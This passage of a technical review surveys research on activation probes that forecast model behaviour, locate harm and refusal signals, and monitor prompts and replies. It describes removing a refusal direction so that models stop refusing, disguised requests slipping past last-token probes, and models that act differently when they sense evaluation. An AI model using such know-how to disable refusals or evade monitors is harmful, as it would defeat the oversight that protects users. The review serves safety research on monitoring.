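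Four of the ten probes used much the same recipe as the sleeper-agent probe. Donnelly and colleagues subtracted activations for statements such as "You are talking to a real user" from those for statements such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Just before the model began reasoning, these probes had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, so a recipe that was almost perfect on sleeper agents was useless here. One likely reason is that the section sign depends on many kinds of test-like cues instead of one fixed trigger. Another is that Anthropic built and tested each probe on the same model, while Donnelly and colleagues built theirs before the extra training and tested them after it.

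Anthropic's persona vectors, from 2025, apply a similar method to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a written description of a trait. It averages the model's activations with and without the trait, then subtracts one average from the other. A developer could then use the activation at the end of the prompt to forecast how strongly the reply will show the trait. The results on evaluation awareness are a good reason to test such forecasts on ordinary prompts, because a trait is easy to predict when the prompt openly asks for it.

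### Forecasting the model's choices

Forecasts of a model's answers have been more successful. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B write a short explanation before answering each classification question. They trained a linear probe to predict the eventual answer from the layer 18 (of 32) activation at the final prompt token.

The probe makes a prediction only when its confidence is above a threshold. Ashok and May set this threshold at the lowest level above which at least 90% of the probe's predictions on held-out examples were right. Below it, the model writes its explanation and answers as usual. Across 27 datasets, this method reduced computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4%, which suggests that the prompt often determined the answer before the model wrote any reasoning.

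How often the probe was confident depended heavily on the behaviour it was predicting. It was confident in 83% of cases when predicting whether the model would refuse a malicious request, but in 44% and 15% of cases on two datasets that tested whether the model would decline an unanswerable question. More than 90% of these predictions were right. When predicting whether a reply would follow a required JSON format, the probe was confident in at least 8% of cases on two datasets and in none on a third. When predicting whether the model would express low confidence, it was confident in only about 4% of cases. Predictions also tended to be worse for longer replies, but the correlation was weak (about −0.06).

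Very short replies are the easiest to predict. Bakker and Louizos asked models multiple-choice questions and predicted the chosen option from the end-of-prompt position with an AUROC of at least 0.995. This is unsurprising, because the answer is the next word the model writes. A standard linear probe at the same position also predicted which option was correct, with an AUROC between 0.855 and 0.992 depending on the dataset.

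Asking a model how it will behave seems a poor substitute for reading its activations. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. The models' answers described reasonably how AI systems behave in general, but contained little specific to each model. Larger models were no better at this.

### Correctness before the answer

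A probe that predicts whether an answer will be correct might likewise detect only that some questions are hard for every model. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested this by comparing probes on six models with classifiers given only the text of the question.

Each probe was trained on trivia questions, using the activation at the question's last token, and then tested on other topics. The alternatives included a text classifier and asking the model how confident it was. The probes beat the best alternative by 5 to 18 AUROC points on questions about which country a city is in, and by 10 to 22 points on the birth years of notable people. On the original trivia questions, however, the text classifier did slightly better than the probes. Much of a question's difficulty can therefore be predicted from its text alone, but the activations contain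 additional information about what a particular model can answer.

The trivia probes were close to chance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, but success on some multi-step tasks can be predicted. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.842 for predicting whether a model's code would be correct, after removing the effect of prompt length from the activations. Prompt length alone gave 0.657.

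Long reasoning can make success harder to forecast. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b at its high reasoning setting. A linear probe predicted with an AUROC of only 0.64 whether most of five attempts would be correct. A small neural network reached 0.76, so some of the information was present in a form the linear probe could not use.

Ashok and May got a more negative result. Their probes were near chance at predicting wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because of the format, since a model that guesses between two options will be right half the time, and no signal about its knowledge can predict which guesses succeed. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions for this reason.

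### Reading again after the answer

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used the same questions to compare probes for correctness before and after the answer. They let the models write full replies and trained a separate probe for each position. One position was the last token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table shows the AUROC at three positions for trivia questions, sentences that test gender bias (Winobias) and maths problems.

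| Model and task | End of question | Answer words | End of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trivia | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B, Winobias | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B, maths | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3-8B, trivia | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B, Winobias | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3-8B, maths | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

Probing at the answer words improved the AUROC by 0.06 to 0.23 over probing the question alone, with the largest gains in maths. Probing at the end of the reply helped much less, and for Mistral on trivia it was worse than probing the question alone. A monitor that reads the reply therefore has to locate the answer words to get the full gain. Orgad and colleagues used another language model to do this, which takes extra computation.

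Randomness can't explain these gains, because the models always chose the most probable next token and so gave only one answer to each question. In principle, a probe on the question could have been perfect. The information must have been easier for a linear probe to use once the model had written the answer.

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) investigated where that information comes from, using 12 models and four sets of factual questions. They trained probes to detect false answers, then stopped later tokens from attending to the key words in the question. The probes' predictions changed for some answers but not others. Blocking attention to randomly chosen words in the question had little effect.

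The researchers then removed the question and ran the model over its answer alone. The probe's verdicts changed in the same cases as in the earlier test and held in the rest. In the stable cases, the probe was relying on information in the answer itself, such as how the model represents the name it has just written. A probe on the prompt can't access that information. The stable cases more often involved obscure subjects, and the model's answers to them were less accurate. Probing the answer may therefore add the most where the model is least reliable.

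### The limit set by random sampling

Random sampling limits the AUROC of even a perfect probe on the prompt. Suppose a service receives two equally common types of prompt. Risky prompts lead to a bad reply 90% of the time, and safe ones 10%. The best possible probe gives every risky prompt a score of 0.9 and every safe prompt 0.1.

To find its AUROC, take one random bad reply and one random good reply. The bad reply came from a risky prompt with probability 0.9, and the good reply came from a safe prompt with probability 0.9. There are three possible results:

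- The bad reply has the higher score: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- The scores are tied because both prompts are of the same type: 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18
- The good reply has the higher score: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. More training data or a larger probe can't raise it. If the rates were 70% and 30%, the limit would be 0.70. When all the replies come from the same prompt, every pair is tied and the limit is 0.5.

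The limit disappears when the model always outputs the most probable token. Orgad et al. and Moreno Cencerrado et al. both generated answers this way, so their results don't include this source of error. Probes on a service that samples its replies would probably be somewhat worse at predicting individual outcomes.

The clearest measurements of this limit concern the length of replies, which engineers want to predict so that they can schedule work efficiently. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction*, divide the error of any forecast made from the prompt into two parts:

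average squared error = average variance of length for a given prompt + average squared gap between the forecast and that prompt's mean length

A better predictor can reduce only the second part. To measure the first, Shi and colleagues had Qwen3-32B answer each of 300 prompts 200 times. For the median prompt, the standard deviation of the answer's length was 134 tokens. By their estimate, even a perfect predictor would come within 100 tokens of the actual length only 57.9% of the time. The predictors they tested had very different designs but similar accuracy, close to this limit. *How Much is Left?* (2026) found something similar for Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems, where a probe's error at the end of the prompt was 1.22 to 1.41 times the spread between repeated replies.

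Safety researchers could measure the same limit by sampling several replies to each prompt and counting the bad ones. Donnelly and colleagues sampled replies eight times, but they reported only the overall rate of section signs on each benchmark. On 200 prompts from EvalAwareBench, the average rate was about 12%. This could mean that 12% of the prompts produce the sign every time, and then a perfect probe would score 1. It could also mean that every prompt produces it 12% of the time, and then no probe on the prompt could score above 0.5.

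The variation between the eight runs gives a rough indication of how much the outcome depends on chance. If the prompt fully determined the outcome, the rate would be the same in every run. On EvalAwareBench, if every prompt had the same 12% chance, the rate would have a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points, and the actual figure was 1.9. On BBH, the same calculation gives 3.4 points, but the actual figure was 1.1. Eight runs are too few for a precise estimate, but chance seems to matter more on EvalAwareBench, where the best probe failed, than on BBH, where it did well.

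A probe can avoid this limit if it predicts the odds instead of a single outcome. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict how much a model's answers to a question vary in meaning. To create the labels, they sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy of the groups. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, while groups of five, three and two give 1.03 nats. High entropy suggests that the model may be making up its answer.

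This entropy depends on the question and the model, not on which answer the model happens to give. Probes at the end of the prompt predicted it almost as well as probes near the end of the answer, which had AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95. But some of the highest scores were on BioASQ, a dataset with many yes-or-no questions. Answers to these questions have little room to vary, so a probe can score well just by recognising them.

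For a safety monitor, the equivalent label is the share of bad replies among several sampled from the same prompt. This label suits a service that sends risky prompts to a stricter model or a human reviewer. In the example with two types of prompt, blocking every risky prompt would prevent 90% of bad replies but also 10% of good ones. To catch the remaining bad replies without blocking every prompt, the monitor has to read what the model writes.

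## Where does a model register that a request is harmful, and where does it settle on refusing?

A chat model seems to register harm while it reads the request, and to settle on refusing a few tokens later, at the template markers that end the prompt. A probe on the request therefore comes closest to measuring whether the model represents the request as harmful. A probe at the end-of-prompt position comes closer to measuring whether the model is about to refuse, and a probe on the reply can detect the refusal itself. The three probes usually agree, because chat models refuse most openly harmful requests. They disagree when a model refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one, which are the cases a monitor is meant to catch. In reasoning models, the decision whether to refuse can also come much later, during the chain of thought.

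### A single direction for refusal

Much of this research builds on Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the template tokens after each instruction. For every layer l and template position i, they computed a difference of means:

r(l, i) = average activation over harmful instructions − average activation over harmless instructions

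A model with 32 layers and five template tokens after the request has 160 of these candidates. The researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts while changing little else about the model's behaviour.

They tested the method on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the chosen direction from every activation largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

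According to *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), one reason to use template tokens is that their activations contain less of the request's subject matter.

Arditi and colleagues sorted their instructions by whether they were harmful, rather than by whether the models refused them, and named the "refusal direction" for its effect on replies. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and hardly any of the harmless ones, so the direction could have represented harm, refusal or a mixture of the two.

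Refusal also involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each. Safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of tasks that the model can't do or that the user hasn't specified properly. Steering along any of these directions gives much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but a probe trained only on safety refusals could miss the other kinds.

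### Harm and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harm from refusal by studying a model's errors, which were harmful instructions it accepted and harmless ones it refused. At both the last instruction token and the end-of-prompt position, activations for refused harmful instructions formed one cluster and those for accepted harmless instructions formed another. The researchers then checked which cluster was nearer to the activations for each kind of error.

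At the last token of the instruction, the model's activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, even when the model accepted a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one. At the end-of-prompt position, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse, so an accepted harmful instruction was nearer to the accepted harmless ones.

Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction, the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters at the last instruction token. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed a test where their effects would differ.

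Zhao and colleagues described a request to the model, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. In one example, the user wants to make a cake, and the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No".

That unchanged "No" is weak evidence on its own, because "No" is both the correct answer and a word that can express refusal. The model's response to a harmful request is more informative. When the user wants to make a bomb, the model answers "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changes this to "No", which would mean that making a bomb couldn't cause harm. A direction that represented harm should have made "Certainly" more likely, so the refusal direction seems to push the model towards words of refusal regardless of the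 question.

The harm signal can therefore remain even when the model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that it changed little even in models fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in longer conversations. In most settings, directions from the instruction token separated harmful cases better than directions from the template tokens.

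Zhao and colleagues turned the harm reading into a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster that its activation falls into. On several kinds of disguised request, it performed about as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a language model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text. The widest reported gap was on persuasive rewordings, where Latent Guard, using Qwen2's activations, was 75% accurate and Llama Guard was 17.8% accurate. Results on harmless requests matter too, because a detector could catch every harmful request by flagging everything. Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard was also particularly good at recognising harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

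### The token that ends the request

Probing at the last instruction token has a weakness because that token varies between requests, and might be "bomb" in one and a question mark in another. If harmful and harmless training examples tend to end differently, a probe can learn to detect the endings instead of the harm.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found strong signs of this. They gave the same safety training to billion-parameter base models from 75 pretraining runs (25 datasets with three random seeds each). For each model, they then computed a harm direction at the last instruction token, following Zhao and colleagues, and scored a large set of prompts along it.

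In 71 of the 75 runs, the last token of the instruction explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the harm scores, so requests that ended in the same token got nearly the same score, whatever they asked for. This is probably because 84% of the harmful instructions used to compute the direction ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones.

How the prompts end affects the difference of means. Let W be the average contribution of a final word to the activation, and P the average contribution of any other ending, such as a full stop. The harmful average contains 0.84W + 0.16P, and the harmless average contains 0.19W + 0.81P. The difference of means therefore includes 0.65(W − P), which separates prompts that end in a word from those that don't, in addition to any difference the harm itself makes. If the final token affects the activation much more than the harm does, this term makes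 up most of the difference.

A probe can look good on such data without detecting any harm. Suppose it gives a high score to every instruction that ends in a word and a low score to the rest. It scores a random harmful instruction above a random harmless one with probability 0.84 × 0.81 = 0.68, and ties them with probability 0.84 × 0.19 + 0.16 × 0.81 = 0.29. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is about 0.83. A held-out sample from the same datasets would give the same result, because its endings would differ in the same way. On real traffic, endings may have nothing to do with harm, in which case the AUROC would fall to 0.5.

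The same confound could produce part of what Zhao and colleagues saw. If most harmful instructions end one way and most harmless ones another, their activations at the last instruction token will form two clusters whether or not the model refuses. Harmful instructions that the model accepted would then cluster with those it refused, as Zhao and colleagues found. The steering results are harder to explain this way, because it isn't obvious why a direction for sentence endings would change a model's answer about whether a cake could cause harm. Zhao and colleagues also used larger models.

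Chang and colleagues' results don't rule out a real harm signal. They subtracted the average score for prompts with the same last token from each prompt's score, which removes the effect of the ending. In 21 of the 25 datasets, the remaining scores of models trained on the same data still correlated at 0.74 on average, so the models had something else in common. That may be harm, but this test can't identify it. In the four runs where the ending explained only 3% to 5% of the variation, the researchers don't know what the direction measures.

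Llorente-Saguer (2026) provides better evidence in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*. He removed the final punctuation from every prompt before computing activations, then took the maximum of each activation entry over all the request's tokens instead of using only the last one. Directions built from 100 examples per class reached an average AUROC of 0.982 across 12 small models. The test prompts included three sources not used to build the directions, one of which was a set of harmless requests that look harmful. Harm can therefore be detected while the model reads the request, without help from that punctuation, although other differences in style between the datasets may remain.

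Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation because every instruction in AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, ended in a full stop, while most of the harmless instructions did not. Chang and colleagues found the opposite pattern, even though both studies drew on AdvBench for harmful instructions and on versions of the Alpaca dataset for harmless ones. Different copies of the datasets may explain the discrepancy. Developers should count the final punctuation marks in the files they use, then strip or balance them before training a probe.

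Token identity affects the comparison less at the end of the prompt, because every prompt has the same token there and its own contribution cancels when the developer subtracts one average from the other. But attention can still carry information about the instruction's ending forward to that position. In Chang and colleagues' models, the last instruction token explained 19% to 57% of the variation in refusal scores at the final template token.

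### An intention to refuse at the end of the prompt

High accuracy on ordinary test sets doesn't show whether a probe detects harm or refusal. Llorente-Saguer found that a direction from the request's tokens and one from the end-of-prompt position were nearly perpendicular, at about 73°. Each direction still had an AUROC of at least 0.91 when applied to the other's activations. This is to be expected when models refuse almost everything harmful in the test set, because a probe for either property then ranks the prompts correctly.

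To separate refusal from the text of the prompt, Chang and colleagues compared pairs of models trained on the same data with different random seeds. Both models read the same prompt, so the wording alone can't explain why one refuses more often. They sampled 20 replies from each model to every prompt, then calculated the difference between the two models' scores along their refusal directions and the difference in their refusal rates for each prompt.

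At the final template token, the model with the higher score tended to refuse more. The correlation across 72 pairs was 0.575 after correcting for sampling noise, and 0.580 after also removing the effect of the instruction's last token. Scores along the harm direction were barely correlated with refusal, with correlations no stronger than 0.14. The final template token therefore contains information about what a particular model will do, beyond the content of the request.

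Of the seven template tokens after the instruction, only the last two were strongly related to refusal in these models, and only in the later layers. The correlation of 0.575 came from layer 13 of 16. Arditi and colleagues' procedure for choosing a direction excludes layers that late, so a developer who copies it may find a direction that works well for steering but end up probing in a poor place.

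Chang and colleagues also changed the refusal score to test whether this would change behaviour. Raising it by two standard deviations at the last prompt token and every token of the reply cut the non-refusal rate on disguised harmful requests from 48% to 21%. In another test, they gave one model the scores that a second model had on the same prompts. This closed about half of the gap between the two models' level of agreement and that of two copies from the same pretraining run. Giving the scores to the wrong prompts reduced agreement. The direction therefore helps cause refusal, but the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from the end of the prompt, because the changes continued through the reply.

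Models seem to differ in what information they use to settle on refusing. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) copied parts of the activations from one request to a closely matched one in the open model OLMo-3. Copying a single harm direction changed refusal about as much as copying a larger set of directions for moral content, but the model's moral judgements changed more as the set grew. About three-quarters of the input to refusal came from outside this moral content. A less direct comparison suggests that refusal in Llama-3.1-8B depends on a broader range of moral content, so the result may not apply to other model families.

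Reblitz-Richardson also found that activations at the end of the prompt vary in only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions, compared with more than 33 over the words of the request. In a space that small, unrelated directions overlap by chance. This may help explain why the best of 1,000 random directions did so well on Anthropic's sleeper agents, which the researchers also probed at the final prompt token. The AUROC of a probe at this position means little without a comparison with random directions.

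The two signals also seem to develop at different times. In OLMo-3, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model, so most of it came from safety training. The harm signal develops earlier. In three of the four model families that Llorente-Saguer tested, a harm direction from the base model lost at most 0.01 of AUROC when applied to the chat model, though in Gemma-3 it lost 0.057. The evidence from steering is more mixed. The exploratory research post *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that directions from late in pretraining affected the chat model only modestly, while those from after safety training affected it much more. A developer might be able to keep a harm probe through a new round of safety training after a quick check, but would probably need to rebuild a refusal probe.

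It is also possible to measure the intention to refuse without activations. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, compute how probable the model finds refusing openings such as "I'm sorry" and agreeing openings such as "Of course" at the end of the prompt:

score = average log-probability of refusing openings − average log-probability of agreeing openings

This score can be used to detect harmful prompts. Averaged over five datasets, its F1 (which combines the share of harmful prompts a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are right) was between 79 and 86 out of 100 for eight models. Asking the same models directly whether a prompt was harmful gave 83 to 87. The score measures what the model is likely to do, so it will tend to miss harmful requests that the model is about to accept. It did worst on the two Qwen3 models, which can reason before they answer, possibly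 because the end of the prompt is too early to find the decision in a reasoning model.

### Refusal during reasoning

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied refusal in four open models using 1,946 prompts. For each prompt, they sampled five chains of thought, then five replies from each chain. A separate evaluator scored each reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

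For many prompts in all four models, replies varied less after one fixed chain of thought than across all five, so the prompt alone had not determined whether the model would refuse. Suppose half of a prompt's chains always lead to refusal and the other half always lead to compliance. The standard deviation of the scores is then 0.5 for the prompt as a whole and 0 once the chain of thought is fixed. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, fixing the chain reduced the average standard deviation to 0.003, so the finished reasoning almost completely determined whether the model refused.

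For these prompts, random sampling during the reasoning limits what a probe at the end of the prompt can predict. A probe at the end of the reasoning doesn't have that limit, but an earlier position may be enough. The researchers picked 32 prompts for which the reasoning made the most difference and resampled the rest of the response from successive points in the reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger one, the first few sentences usually settled the outcome, and often the first sentence alone did. Opening sentences with almost the same meaning could lead consistently to opposite outcomes. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome became clear more gradually, so the best position for a refusal probe depends on the model.

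A single direction also explains less about refusal in reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing a refusal direction reduced refusals less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tasks by 5% to 30%.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a linear probe to track refusal through a model's reasoning. They trained the probe on the final token of 256 examples to distinguish refusals of AdvBench requests from normal replies to everyday requests. They then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

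On harmful requests, the score rose and stayed high through most of the reasoning, even in models that often gave harmful replies. In those models, it dropped sharply at the last few tokens, the template markers that close the reasoning. In better-aligned models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, it dropped little or not at all, and sometimes rose.

Yin and colleagues interpret the high scores as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But the probe could have learned a mixture of harm and refusal, because every refusal in the training data answered a harmful request and every normal reply answered a harmless one. It may mostly detect a harmful subject in the words of the reasoning, and reflect what the model is about to do at the closing markers. That would match the pattern in prompts, where the model represents its judgement of harm at the words of the request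 and its intention to refuse at the template tokens.

Under either interpretation, the drop comes from a small set of attention heads that lowered the refusal score at the closing markers. Disabling 3% of the heads cut the rate of harmful replies to below 10%. Fine-tuning on the examples with the largest drops made models about as safe as standard safety training did, with 1.7% of the data.

How a monitor pools scores therefore changes what it measures. The maximum score over the whole reasoning stays high whether or not the model goes on to refuse, so it can flag harmful requests. To predict whether the model will refuse, the monitor needs the score at the closing markers. If the score is high during the reasoning but low at the end, the model may be about to help with something it has registered as harmful.

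### Harm and refusal in the reply

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the harm and refusal directions to the model's reply. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the reply and used different contrasts for the two directions.

| Direction | Average of | Minus average of | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, prompt | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Last instruction token |
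| Refusal, prompt | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Template token after the request |
| Harm, reply | Harmful replies | Harmless replies | First 32 reply tokens |
| Refusal, reply | Refusals of harmful requests | Harmful replies to the same requests | First 32 reply tokens |

The reply allows a cleaner contrast than any available in the prompt. Its refusal direction comes from comparing refusals with compliant replies to the same requests, so differences between requests can't explain it. In the prompt, the harmfulness and refusal directions come from the same examples and differ only in the position where they are measured.

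At layer 27 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, the harm direction from the prompt was similar to the one from the reply, and so were the two refusal directions. The harm directions were nearly perpendicular to the refusal directions. At layer 12, all four directions overlapped heavily, so a probe there could easily fail to distinguish harm from refusal. The same structure appeared in five model families.

Chua and colleagues also found that the harm signal can appear during the reply even when it was missing at the end of the request. A model may therefore register harm in what it is writing after failing to register it in the request. A probe on the reply could then detect harm that a probe on the prompt would miss. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because the study measured each type of reply at the token where its signal was strongest, and a working monitor wouldn't know that token in advance.

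The refusal direction is less useful in the reply. It was strongly active in some harmful replies that the model completed, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the model has refused. Chua and colleagues suggest that the signal came too late to change the reply. The text alone is often enough to detect a refusal. Arditi and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", although this method can miss unusually worded refusals and wrongly count replies that apologise and then help.

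HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is a training method that tries to make harm and refusal activate together. It measures the cosine similarity of the activations with the harm direction (p_harm) and with the refusal direction (p_ref). On a harmful prompt, it adds a penalty when either falls below a margin m:

penalty = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

With a margin of 0.5, a prompt with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1 has a penalty of 0.4, all from the weak refusal signal. On harmless prompts, the method penalises any positive value of p_harm or p_ref. It applies the same penalties over the first 32 tokens of the reply, so that the model can still refuse if it registers harm only while writing. Across four kinds of disguised request, the method cut the average rate of harmful replies to less than a quarter of the original rate in both main models.

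After this kind of training, the harm and refusal directions were much more closely aligned in the trained layers and the layers after them. This matters for monitoring because a harm probe is a valuable backup when it can still detect a harmful request that the model fails to refuse. If training links the two signals, the probe may fail when refusal does, so a developer who uses a method like HARC should test the harm probe again on harmful requests that the new model accepts.

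## Are harmful exchanges caught more reliably in the prompt or in the reply?

Openly harmful requests are easiest to catch in the prompt, where good probes detect about 95% of them before the model writes anything. Disguised requests get past these probes more often, partly because most of the probes read only the last token. Some harm first appears in the reply, such as dangerous advice in answer to an innocent question, and only a monitor on the reply can catch it. Published probes are much less accurate on that kind of harm. Checking both the prompt and the reply can catch more than checking either alone, but it tends to raise more false alarms.

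Any comparison between the phases depends on what counts as harmful. Most prompt probes are trained on labels for the request. *ForeSight* instead labels each exchange by having an external evaluator judge the finished reply. If a user asks for help with a weapon and the model refuses, the exchange counts as harmful under a request label but not under a reply label. AUROCs from prompt studies and reply studies are therefore not directly comparable.

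### Disguised requests and the last token

Many probes still read a single position. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), for example, trains a small neural network on the activation at the prompt's last token in Llama-3.1-8B. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, tested how well such probes work when the same harmful request is disguised.

The study covered three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each probe compressed the activation at the final prompt token to 64 numbers and classified the result. Doda trained the probes only on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on new harmful requests, disguised versions of those requests, and XSTest, whose harmless prompts look unsafe (such as asking how to kill a Python process).

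The probes caught about 95% of the plain requests but only 64% to 87% of the disguised ones. Lowering the threshold would catch more, but the probes already flagged 23% to 36% of the XSTest prompts. Doda also gave the probes more capacity by widening the compressed layer from 64 numbers to 1,024, but this didn't reliably help. Detection of disguised requests rose by 5.8 percentage points in Llama and 0.7 in Mistral, and fell by 7.9 in OLMo3.

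The probes seem to have missed these requests because the directions they used captured little of what set the requests apart from harmless prompts. Doda took the average difference between the missed requests and ordinary harmless prompts, and calculated how much of it lay in the directions that the last-token probe could use. The share was 3.5% of the squared length in Llama, compared with 9.0% for the difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts. A random direction would have about 1.6%, because the probe uses 64 of 4,096 dimensions.

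Doda also applied the same probes to earlier tokens. At the final token, the probes had missed 250, 118 and 328 disguised requests in the three models, out of 900 per model. Doda could find the original wording in 87, 65 and 127 of those, and in every case the probe scored above its threshold somewhere within that wording. The peak score there averaged at least 0.946 in each model, while the score at the final token averaged 0.17 or less. Undisguised harmful requests still scored high at the final token.

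When Doda took the maximum score over all the tokens, the probes flagged every disguised request, but they also flagged every XSTest prompt. In Llama, the average peak was 0.998 both for the harmless XSTest prompts and for the missed requests. High peaks therefore don't show that the probes detected harm at earlier tokens. The probes were trained only on final tokens, so their scores at other positions may mean very little. Finding out whether earlier tokens contain a usable signal requires training a detector on them.

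### Scoring the whole prompt

Doda did this with a model of how activations change over the course of a prompt. The method first reduces each token's activation to 64 numbers, keeping the directions in which activations vary most. It then fits two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as the output of a process that moves between a few unseen states (two in this case), each with its own typical range of activations. For a new prompt with T tokens, the score is

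score = (log-likelihood under the harmful model − log-likelihood under the harmless model) / T

Suppose a 20-token prompt has a log-likelihood of −1,840 under the harmful model and −1,880 under the harmless one. The score is the difference per token, 40 / 20 = 2, and a positive score indicates harm. If instead one token's log-likelihood were 10 higher under the harmful model, but each of the other 19 were 1 higher under the harmless model, the score would be (10 − 19) / 20 = −0.45. The one suspicious token would not be enough to make the score positive, whereas with maximum pooling it would determine the result.

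Doda set the threshold using only plain training prompts. The new method caught 236 of the 250 disguised requests that the Llama probe had missed, 106 of 118 for Mistral and 310 of 328 for OLMo3. It also flagged fewer harmless prompts.

| Model | Disguised requests caught, last token | Disguised requests caught, whole prompt | XSTest flagged, last token | XSTest flagged, whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
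| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The method is probably less accurate than these figures suggest. XSTest prompts are short and undisguised, and Doda didn't test harmless requests in the same disguises as the harmful ones. The table would look just as good if the method were responding to the unusual form of a disguised prompt rather than to the request inside it. Longer prompts also tended to score higher in most of the test sets, with a correlation of up to 0.48. Doda presents the method as a way to diagnose failures, not as a finished detector. The results do show that a prompt contains information that a last-token probe can't use, so a missed request is not in itself a reason to wait for the reply.

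Combining probes from several layers is another way to detect more harmful exchanges from the prompt. Liu, He and colleagues did this in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* with Sentinel, a detector that runs before generation begins. Sentinel missed half as many harmful prompts as the models themselves failed to refuse, and its accuracy stayed above 94% under attack.

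### Probes that recognise the dataset

High accuracy on plain requests can also be misleading. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained last-token probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using one set of malicious prompts and one set of harmless ones for each probe. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two sets was almost always above 98%.

The probes missed most harmful prompts from other sources, catching between 0.4% and 43.4% of AdvBench and between 0% and 30.5% of HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. The probes that did worst were trained on malicious examples from a set called ForbiddenQuestions. Those examples were presumably questions, whereas AdvBench and the harmless training set, Alpaca, consist mostly of instructions. A probe could have learned to classify questions as malicious and instructions as harmless, which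 would explain why it did far worse than guessing.

Three further tests support the idea that the probes learned the form of the prompts. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases had an accuracy of 84% to 100% on the original datasets, so telling them apart didn't require understanding harm. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious prompts with harmless ones and leave the rest alone, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% as harmless.

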